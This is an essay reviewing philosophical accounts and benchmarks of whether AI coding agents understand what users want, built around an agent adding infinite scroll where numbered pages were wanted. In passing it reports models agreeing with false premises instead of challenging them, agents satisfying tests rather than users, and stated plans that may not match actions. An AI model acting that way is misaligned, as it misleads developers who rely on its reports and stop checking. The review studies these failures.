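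The survey predates the models now in use, but the positions behind its two answers are older than the survey and have changed less than the models. Each position implies a different reason why an agent builds infinite scroll for a developer who wanted numbered pages, and a different way to prevent it.

### Form without meaning

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a closed room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which characters to copy out in response to which others, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of the exchange, although he does everything a computer running the same program would do. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

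Critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Neither side has a test to settle this, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. For the same reason, the argument can't be used to predict how often agents misread users, since an agent could choose numbered pages every time and still fail Searle's standard.

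Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the idea a more testable form in a 2020 thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the line and answers one islander in the other's place. It can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer because it has encountered only the words. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. The octopus has access only to the expressions, and they argue that the same is true of a model that learns from text.

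Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system that learns only from language will always fall well short of human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes the line in *Jagged Intelligence*, a sceptical essay published in The Yale Review in June 2026.

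One difficulty with the octopus argument is that people have written a great deal about bears and about making weapons from sticks, so an octopus that had listened to the whole internet could describe several weapons. Current models also learn from more than text. Many train on images, and a coding agent runs its code and reads the errors.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reply in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that such competence depends on people, who connect words to things through experience, and that models exploit text in which people have already made the connection. The paper describes two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. In the first, the person reads and interprets what others have written and can check it against experience. In the second, the person prompts a trained model, which has no direct access to the world.

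Part of this framework deals with ambiguous requests. Write P(h) for the set of claims that a well-informed person in situation h could draw from reliable sources. If people in different situations type the same prompt, an answer is safe for all of them only if it stays within the intersection of their sets:

safe(prompt) = ⋂ P(h), over every situation h that leads to that prompt

Developers who type "add pagination" may want numbered pages or infinite scroll, and agree only that the list should load in portions. An agent has to build something specific, so it must guess unless it first asks which they want. This reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to a human contractor who gets the same two words from a stranger. It supports the premise that requests are underspecified, but does little to support the claim that machines lack meaning.

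Word associations provide more direct evidence of a difference between people and models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list what comes to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, using the instructions from an earlier psychology experiment. They sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. They compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more associations with other words and fewer feelings than people did. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did not reliably do better.

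The result changed when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to such things as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models have most of the knowledge but don't use it the way people do. This is a problem for the octopus argument, which implies that they can't have the knowledge at all. An agent might likewise be able to explain, when asked, why some readers get lost in infinite scroll, yet not consider it while building the list. But the experiment involved free association, and nobody has shown that the same gap affects how models read requests.

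If meaning comes from contact with things, agents should misread people mostly when a request depends on something felt, seen or done, such as how a list on a phone responds to touch. Letting the agent use the page and watch how the user reacts would then help more than giving it more text.

### Understanding as competence

A rival tradition judges understanding by what a system can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer takes this stance when they expect it to capture an undefended queen because it wants to win and can see the opportunity. For Dennett, having beliefs just means that such predictions work reliably and that other ways of describing the machine don't predict as well in practice.

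Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, considers it a mistake to take this stance towards language models, arguing that nothing happens inside the computer except digital electronics and that the intelligence lies in how people interpret the output. The argument about electronics would also rule out intelligence in people, since a physiologist could say something similar about the chemistry of brains. The argument about interpretation is stronger. The students in Garfinkel's experiment found coherent advice in random answers, and computer scientists have long known the same tendency as the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that people believed understood them.

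Dennett's test can withstand this worry if it depends on successful prediction rather than on the feeling of being understood. The agent does fairly badly on that test in the infinite scroll case. A developer who treats the agent as wanting what the developer wants will predict numbered pages and be wrong, while someone who treats it as wanting to pass the tests won't be surprised by either result.

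Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned competence into a definition in 2007: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

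Under this definition, an agent could score close to the maximum while misreading every user it met. Reward comes from the environment, so an environment that rewards pleasing one particular developer has to include that developer's wishes. A program that reproduced a person's wishes in any detail would be very long, and each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight in the score, so getting that person right adds almost nothing. Defenders of the definition can answer that an agent so good at unfamiliar environments would treat a new user as another one. That seems likely, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

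Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview quoted in Mitchell's Yale Review essay that a network trained to predict text accurately learns "more and more aspects of the world, of people", including their hopes and motivations. An example in the same essay shows why this is plausible. The sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" might continue with "expected" or "deserved" but is unlikely to continue with "grapes". A model that knows what grades mean to students has an advantage in predicting the next word.

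Good prediction can also come from shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT came close to human performance. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to give away the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did little better than chance.

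Mitchell's essay gives a later example, in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis one day, 58 the next and twice the first number on the third, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". Every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. A model that subtracts the five treats the remark as relevant. Under Grice's maxim of relation, a listener in conversation would have reason to do the same, but people who set puzzles add distractions on purpose.

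These models are old by current standards. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if correlations on a vast scale produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. If the competence account is right, misreadings should become rarer as models improve, and most of those that remain should come from missing information. A capable agent with access to the team's files and messages should do about as well as a capable new employee. It may still serve people with unusual tastes badly, because its knowledge of people in general would lead it to expect common preferences.

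### Situated and social accounts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, argued that people understand a situation by already being in it, with a body, skills, habits and something at stake, rather than by knowing about people in general. This background lets them see what matters before they start to reason. Dreyfus thought nobody could write it all down as facts and rules, because knowing when a rule applies takes yet more background.

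The computer scientist Terry Winograd had built a celebrated program that obeyed typed commands about toy blocks, but he came to a similar view in a 1986 book with Fernando Flores. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, can't find any, and then learns that the water is in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true, but whether it is a good one depends on why the person asked. It would be useless to someone thirsty but might help someone worried about humidity. Winograd and Flores also held that speaking involves commitment. If a colleague says "I'll use numbered pages", others can hold the colleague to it. In their view, a machine can't make commitments in this sense, so the responsibility stays with the people who build and use it.

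Dreyfus directed his criticism mostly at programs made of hand-written rules, whereas language models absorb a great deal of background from examples. A current model would almost certainly guess that someone asking about water in the refrigerator wants a drink. The situated view's remaining points are that understanding depends on local practice, which training text barely covers, and on having a stake in the outcome. Mitchell's essay adds that people, unlike language models, actively seek information and care about the consequences of their actions.

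Caring may matter less than this suggests. A contractor with no feelings about a website can read its style guide and get the list right. But someone who will have to live with the wrong list has a reason to look for the style guide or ask a question, and an agent needs a substitute for that reason. The situated view predicts that agents will do well on tasks that supply their own background and badly on tasks that depend on local practice, however capable the model. If so, agents would need a continuing role in the team's work, where people correct them and they retain the corrections.

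In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes AI models as "cultural technologies" like writing, libraries and Wikipedia, which give people access to what other people have created. She calls it misguided to think of them as individual agents. A library can't misunderstand a reader, but if most of its books on pagination are about infinite scroll, a vague request will probably bring back infinite scroll, and the reader should have asked for something more specific. This view fits the explanation that people tell agents too little.

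Unlike libraries, however, agents edit files and delete databases, so a better comparison is bureaucracy, which Mitchell's essay includes among the cultural technologies. A bureaucracy acts on people's requests and can follow every procedure correctly while giving applicants something they never wanted. On Gopnik's view, agents should tend towards whatever is most common in the material they learned from, so people with common wishes would seldom notice a problem.

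### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because with enough training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can build a system that reaches almost any level of skill at one task but is good at nothing else. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

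Chollet's ARC tests apply this idea. The latest, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game responds and plan a way to win. The games avoid language and require only elementary concepts. People can solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

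Scores rose quickly after that, partly because of how the tests were run. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, scored 7.8% in the official setup. According to The Decoder, this setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material.

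GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model could carry forward only its own notes, and up to 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning. In the second setup, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median successful player among about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had tested earlier. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a special setup. Measured in actions, then, the best models now learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do.

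ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the problem of misread requests than most tests are, because nobody tells the player the goal. But its goals are closed-ended and its rules deterministic, as ARC Prize acknowledges. The game reacts to wrong guesses, and completing a level confirms a right one. The agent gets no comparable feedback in the developer's project, where the infinite scroll runs and the tests pass. Exploring a live database can also do damage, while a game takes only a few extra moves to explore.

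In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, expects much the same limit. Marcus feels vindicated that Astra writes compact symbolic descriptions of each game, but says the key question is how robust that ability is. Marcus suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks and do best where someone can verify the result.

One objection to Chollet's account is that a system can match people at learning and still build the wrong list. A reasonable reply is that users rarely give an agent the chance to learn about them. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so what an agent learns about a developer doesn't change the model itself. If so, agents should make most of their mistakes early in a session and need only one correction for each. The same mistakes should return in the next session unless the agent has a record of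 the corrections. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% also shows that a model can look much less capable than it is when it loses its earlier reasoning.

### Understanding of several kinds

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that people and models may understand in different ways. People rely on concepts, which are compact mental models of causes and need little data. They draw a comparison with astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's complicated circles upon circles to Newton's concise explanation in terms of gravity. Language models rely on statistical correlations on a scale no person could manage. This suits problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, while human concepts are better suited to problems with little data and clear causes. One developer's wishes about one list look like a problem with little data.

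Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed three levels of understanding in 2025, drawing on research into the inner workings of models. Conceptual understanding connects the different forms one thing can take. State-of-the-world understanding connects facts and tracks changes in them. Principled understanding replaces memorised cases with the rule behind them.

All three levels matter for the pagination request. An agent may have the concept, recognising numbered pages and infinite scroll as two forms of the same thing, but not know that every other list on the site uses numbered pages. Or it may know about the other lists but not why they use numbered pages. Perhaps the team chose them so that customers could quote a page number on the telephone. An agent that didn't know this would add numbered pages even to an internal log that no customer sees.

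The different kinds of understanding make separate predictions, which answers the objection that a theory with enough kinds will fit whatever an agent does. An agent that misreads a request because it doesn't know about the site's other lists should stop doing so once it reads the files, whereas one that lacks a principle should still go wrong in new cases after reading them. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a model can use several mechanisms side by side for the same task, some principled and some crude. If so, an agent may read a request correctly in one wording and misread it in another with the same meaning.

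Mitchell's essay is about "jagged intelligence", which means excellent performance on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. In people, one skill often predicts another, but Mitchell argues that this isn't true of models. If so, an agent that can rewrite a database engine might misread a two-word request, and a task's difficulty would be a poor guide to whether the agent will understand the person who set it.

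### What a proof shows about reading a person

Mathematical results from late 2026 weaken part of Mitchell's case. The essay suggests that models struggle with tasks sufficiently unlike their training data, and that high scores may reflect questions the models had already seen. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which optimisation problems have no fast approximate solution. In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). These problems were open, so the models could not have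 memorised the proofs from earlier work.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) is impatient with sceptics who respond to each achievement by saying nobody ever doubted it and then naming another as the real test. The criticism is fair against anyone who still says models only recombine familiar phrases. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical construction unlike the ones researchers had been using.

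The proofs are much weaker evidence about how well models understand what people want, because a conjecture is a very unusual request. Its statement determines what counts as an answer, regardless of who asks or why, and a program can check the result. A model can therefore work on such a problem for weeks without knowing anything about the person who wants it solved. In terms of the assistance game, both players know θ from the start.

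The proofs do require some inference, because mathematicians leave out what seems obvious to their readers and a model that builds on their papers has to fill the gaps. But mathematicians share these missing assumptions, which appear in thousands of other papers, so a model can infer them more easily than one developer's unstated preference.

Even in mathematics, what people ask for can differ from what they want. Aaronson writes that mathematicians won't be satisfied with millions of lines of Lean until they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. The Unique Games paper proved the conjecture but did little to help readers understand why it is true. Moshkovitz's first impressions, sent as text messages on the night of its release, were that the paper was so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. It mentioned earlier work without explaining why that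 work could be used despite known impossibility results, and its citations were often irrelevant.

When Moshkovitz asked Astra for the main claims about one component of the proof, though, it gathered them from across the paper. This resembles the word-association results, in which models had knowledge they used mainly when asked for it. The comparison is loose, since these are one expert's reactions over one evening, and human mathematicians also publish papers that few people can read. OpenAI may not have made readability a priority across hundreds of results.

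The proofs rule out some explanations of the infinite scroll. An agent built on a model this capable didn't choose it because numbered pages were too hard, or because it can't cope with an unfamiliar project. Any of the four failures could still explain the choice. Proofs are also relatively easy to measure. Mitchell's essay quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study technology and society, arguing that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to represent the contextual work that professionals do.

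### Can a machine have common ground?

Worden says that language models only appear to have common ground. Worden describes common ground as facts that both parties hold in mind, ordered by prominence, with each utterance changing both parties' versions in the same way. For example, if one person says "he will come" when Fred is the only man in sight, both understand that the speaker expects Fred. If the other answers "we will set off then", both know that "then" means when Fred arrives.

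According to Worden, language models have patterns of words where people have facts. The models learned those patterns from people who shared common ground, but they don't share it themselves, although users instinctively assume they do. Nothing keeps a model to one set of assumptions, so it may switch to another halfway through a sentence. Worden proposes adding a separate conventional software component to keep an explicit record of what the user and the system share.

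Worden asserts that models have no facts but gives little argument for it, and recent evidence suggests otherwise. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded where objects were, what the player was carrying and which plans were unfinished. Worden also writes that a language model can't complete a game of chess within the rules, which is hard to reconcile with a model that works out the rules of unfamiliar games and then plays them efficiently. But a model that keeps a stable record of a game may not keep one of what a user believes, and researchers test for that separately.

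Worden's more general argument is that success in tests can't justify trust in a neural network. A program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin could pass 120 tests and fail the next, because no theory connects one entry with another. This is too pessimistic. If the 120 cases are a random sample of real use, passing all of them shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.5%. The argument does hold for use that differs from the sample, such as use by a new team whose habits the tests never covered.

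Poelitz and colleagues suggest that it may not make sense to seek the human kind of common ground, made up of mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, between a person and a language model. In recent experiments, people and models came to use the same names for objects as they talked. Between two people that would be a sign of growing common ground, but a model may just be repeating words already in the conversation. Poelitz and colleagues therefore look for evidence in whether a person and a model can coordinate their actions, and they built their puzzle benchmark to test this.

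Stalnaker's definition can't settle the disagreement, because it applies only to parties who have beliefs about each other. Someone who agrees with Searle will deny that a machine has beliefs, while someone who agrees with Dennett will say it does if attributing beliefs to it helps predict its behavior.

A developer can work with an agent without settling whether it understands. Suppose the agent writes "I'll use numbered pages, like the other lists" before it starts. That sentence would be good evidence that numbered pages will follow if a colleague wrote it, but its value from an agent depends on how often the agent does what it has said. Anyone can count that without deciding whether the agent believes anything. If the agent's words and actions match reliably, the sentence serves the purpose that Clark and Brennan gave to acceptance. If they don't, the sentence is worse than silence, because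 it falsely reassures the developer, who will stop checking.

The accounts overlap, but they predict different things about where misreadings will occur and what will reduce them. Searle's argument isn't in the table because it makes no prediction about either.

| Account | Where agents should misread users | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Form without meaning (Bender and Koller, LeCun and Browning) | Where a request depends on something felt, seen or done | Contact with the product and with the user's reactions |
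| Competence (Dennett, Legg and Hutter, Sutskever) | Where information is missing, and less often as models improve | Better models with access to the relevant records |
| Situated understanding (Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores) | Where the task depends on local practice, however capable the model | A continuing role in the team's work |
| Cultural technology (Gopnik) | Where the user wants something uncommon | More specific requests |
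| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Early in a session, with the same mistakes returning in the next | Corrections that carry over between sessions |
| Several kinds of understanding (Mitchell and Krakauer, Beckmann and Queloz) | Unevenly, with little relation to difficulty and some sensitivity to wording | Finding out which kind is missing, since each needs a different remedy |

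## Tests of whether models track what a person knows

When an agent gets a long job wrong, any of the four failures could be the cause. Short tests narrow down the possibilities. In a two-sentence story or a simple word game, the experimenter knows exactly what each person has seen, so a wrong answer means that the model either lost track of what they had seen or didn't use that information.

### False beliefs

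Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes and wants. The standard test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. The right answer is the original place, so the child has to distinguish the object's real location from the one the character remembers. An agent needs the same skill when it has read every file in a project and the developer has read only a few.

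*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute over whether models can track what a person knows. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman objected in 2023 that models failed when such tasks were changed slightly. In one task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character had been fooled. In a larger comparison in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better than them on irony.

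Those models are now obsolete, and the classic tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Claude, with reasoning on, answered every question correctly in a set of stories about lies, jokes, misunderstandings and double bluffs. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. On one test, the reasoning models did much better when the experimenters removed the multiple-choice options, so some of their errors came from the format of the questions.

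Ullman's objection still applies to models newer than the ones it concerned. A correct answer is good evidence that a model tracks what a person knows only if the model also gives the opposite answer when changing one detail reverses the situation.

### From what someone knows to what they will do

An agent has to act on what a user believes but rarely has to state it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these two abilities separately. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

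| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always recognised that Mary couldn't know about the mould, but many still predicted or judged her behaviour as if she did. GPT-4o's scores were too far below 50% to come from guessing, so it must have been applying the reader's knowledge to Mary fairly consistently. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake inside. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because the snake is dangerous, though the neighbour doesn't know it is there.

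The last column is weaker evidence than the one before it. "Was that reasonable?" can also mean "Was buying mouldy chips a good idea?", and a model that reads it this way will answer no without misjudging what Mary knows. The questions about what Mary will do next are not ambiguous in this way, and GPT-5 still got more than a third of them wrong.

Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer about Mary's knowledge back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67% to 97%, and its score for judging behaviour from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o reached 83% on predictions but only 42% on judgements. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. So these models could often use the fact when the prompt stated it but, as in the word-association experiment, didn't reliably do so without that reminder.

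Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether smaller models lack theory of mind or have it but fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on questions about what a person knew but 28.9% on predicting what the person would do. A reminder alone raised the prediction score to 63.2%. Showing the model an answered question about a related story raised it to 66.0%, but lowered the model's score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. These results suggest that theory of mind involves at least two skills. Saxena and colleagues reasonably caution that improvement with help doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge, since the help supplies some of it.

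The gap also appears outside two-sentence stories. *DialToM* (2026) tested 14 models on real dialogues, comparing how well they inferred a speaker's state of mind with how well they used it to forecast where the conversation would go. All 14 were better at inferring than at forecasting. Among the models that did well at either, Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest difference. The scores for GPT-5 are more than a year old, and several stronger models have come out since, so the exact size of the gap today is uncertain.

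*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a game in which winning depends on reasoning about beliefs, without asking about those beliefs directly. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and have to pick the same word without communicating. In an invented example, one is a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "bread", "anchor", "salt" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "salt", which suits both professions. If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should pick "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to pick anything else. If neither knows, both should ignore their own profession and pick the neutral word, "house".

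Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the study, made the expected choice nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other 13 models made that choice in only 20% to 30% of games, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for how little the other knew. When neither player knew, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider the other's knowledge. This is also the hardest case for a coding agent, which often has to allow for facts that neither it nor the developer has mentioned. The result probably overstates Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability a little, because the same model wrote the scenarios and a copy of itself is easier to predict than a person.

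### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A similar split appears between explaining a concept and using it. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to fill in a line of a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the rhyme had failed. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this pattern after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

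Their argument concerns what an exam can prove. Call an interpretation of a concept f, a function that marks each possible example as right or wrong, and let f* be the correct one. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, which form a set F_h. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions S, called a keystone, such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

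A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have understood the concept, because any human misunderstanding of it would produce at least one wrong answer. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways people don't, so it can answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as a sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. When they sorted examples into right and wrong, their reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means chance, or about 27% wrong answers. GPT-4o also wrote its own examples and counterexamples, and later classified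 about a third of them differently. The reasoning model o3-mini almost never did this.

Whether people would do better is less clear. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that someone who can define a concept can also use it. They support this with examples of errors no person would make, rather than a measured rate of human error. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and then miss it in a story. The argument about exams still holds, but the label "Potemkin" may also fit some human understanding.

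In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) repeated the exercise on later models, using the grid puzzles from Chollet's first ARC test. A model infers a rule from a few examples, then must use it in five ways: write it as a program, sort new examples, invent an example, repair a broken one and work backwards from a result. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in their ordinary form. These three models and two others succeeded at all five uses on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

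Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that got each use right 90% of the time, independently, would get all five right on only 59% of puzzles. Chance variation matters too. GPT-5.4 passed 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 in both. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. It is more telling that models often contradicted a rule they had already written out correctly as a program. An agent's accurate summary of a user's request is therefore weaker evidence that it understood than the same summary from a colleague.

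### Checking and correcting in conversation

In the tests described so far, the model had all the information it needed. In conversation, two people often know different things, and one of them has to notice. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) begins with the example of someone who asks how old the king of France is. A cooperative listener says that France has no king. Answering "65" instead leaves the speaker believing that they both accept the king's existence, which adds a falsehood to their common ground.

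Researchers asked GPT-4o and two small models about the positions of German political parties. Some questions were direct, and others assumed a false position, such as whether voters had discovered that a party wanted something it opposed. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but challenged the false assumption only 38.1% of the time. Even when it answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it challenged the assumption in all three attempts only 53% of the time. It was also better at confirming true statements (89.5%) than at denying false ones (63.6%), which suggests that it tends to agree. A coding agent with the same tendency might respond to a request to "fix the page numbers" on a list that has none by working on something else instead of pointing out the mistake.

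In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues looked for the same kind of behaviour in ordinary dialogue. They gave models the opening of a real conversation between two people, had them write the next turn, and counted grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments. As Lachenmaier and colleagues report, the models' turns were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain such acts. Shaikh's group also found that training on human preferences made these acts even rarer. This supports the premise that training rewards finishing the task, even at the preference stage, where that premise looked weakest. People comparing single answers apparently prefer one that goes straight to the task.

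*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using chatbots. Users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, so the study describes models as three times less likely to clarify than humans. But this compares users with assistants, who have different jobs. In a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns, so by this measure models clarify about as often as human assistants do.

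Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. Models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, and human assistants in 5%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the sets of conversations. Still, it suggests that the models should have asked clarifying questions more often than human assistants, because their guesses were worse or their users' requests were vaguer.

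Early trouble also predicted later trouble. In one set of logs, users corrected or restated something in 12% of turns at the start, but in 30% of turns that came right after a correction or restatement. In another set, the rate went from 8% to 32%. Clark and Brennan's point that faults do more damage the longer they go uncorrected would explain this. A simpler explanation would be that some requests are hard throughout, and logs alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

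Shaikh and colleagues used these logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of about 1,740 opening messages. A model scores a point if it clarifies where users had later needed to correct or clarify something, follows up where users had carried the task further, or simply answers where neither had happened. The models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23%, compared with 33% for choosing at random. They almost always just answered, so they were right 96% of the time when an answer was enough and 2% of the time when it wasn't.

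The RIFTS score makes the models look slightly worse than they were. Someone who types only "I need to remove a heart" clearly needs to be asked a question. But a model also loses marks if it suggests a name for a blog without asking a follow-up question, even though many users wouldn't miss the question. The benchmark shows that these models hardly ever took the initiative, but it is weaker evidence of how often they should have.

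### Settling on shared names

The puzzle benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues tests whether developing shared names for things helps a person and a model work together. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 similar-looking pieces and must rebuild the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. All four puzzles use the same four pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that agrees to call one piece "the checkerboard" in the first puzzle should find the later ones easier.

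Forty people each played a pattern-rebuilding game with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board after each move. Pairs with this shared view rebuilt more patterns exactly, as human pairs did in earlier research. But accuracy didn't improve from one puzzle to the next in either group, and partners had few names in common and shared fewer over time. People soon said "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". The clearest convergence was people adopting GPT-4.1's terms. It referred to pieces by identifiers from its software, and people without a shared view began to write things like "put ID0 on 0,0".

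Human pairs talk more when they can't see each other's work. The human-AI pairs without a shared view did not, and they asked for clarification and corrected each other less often than the pairs with one. When one Worker asked, "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece instead of asking for a description. Another participant had to tell it to rotate a certain piece, then repeat the instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle.

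The study had ten people in each combination of role and view, which is too few to measure small effects, and it used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. It is mainly useful for its method, which scores what a pair builds as well as the words they use.

### Partners with the same training

If missing common ground is the problem, two copies of the same model ought to work together unusually well. They learned from the same text and have the same habits, so they share more background than any two people. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents add different features to separate copies of a program. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's code. The experimenters then merge the two versions and run the tests for both features.

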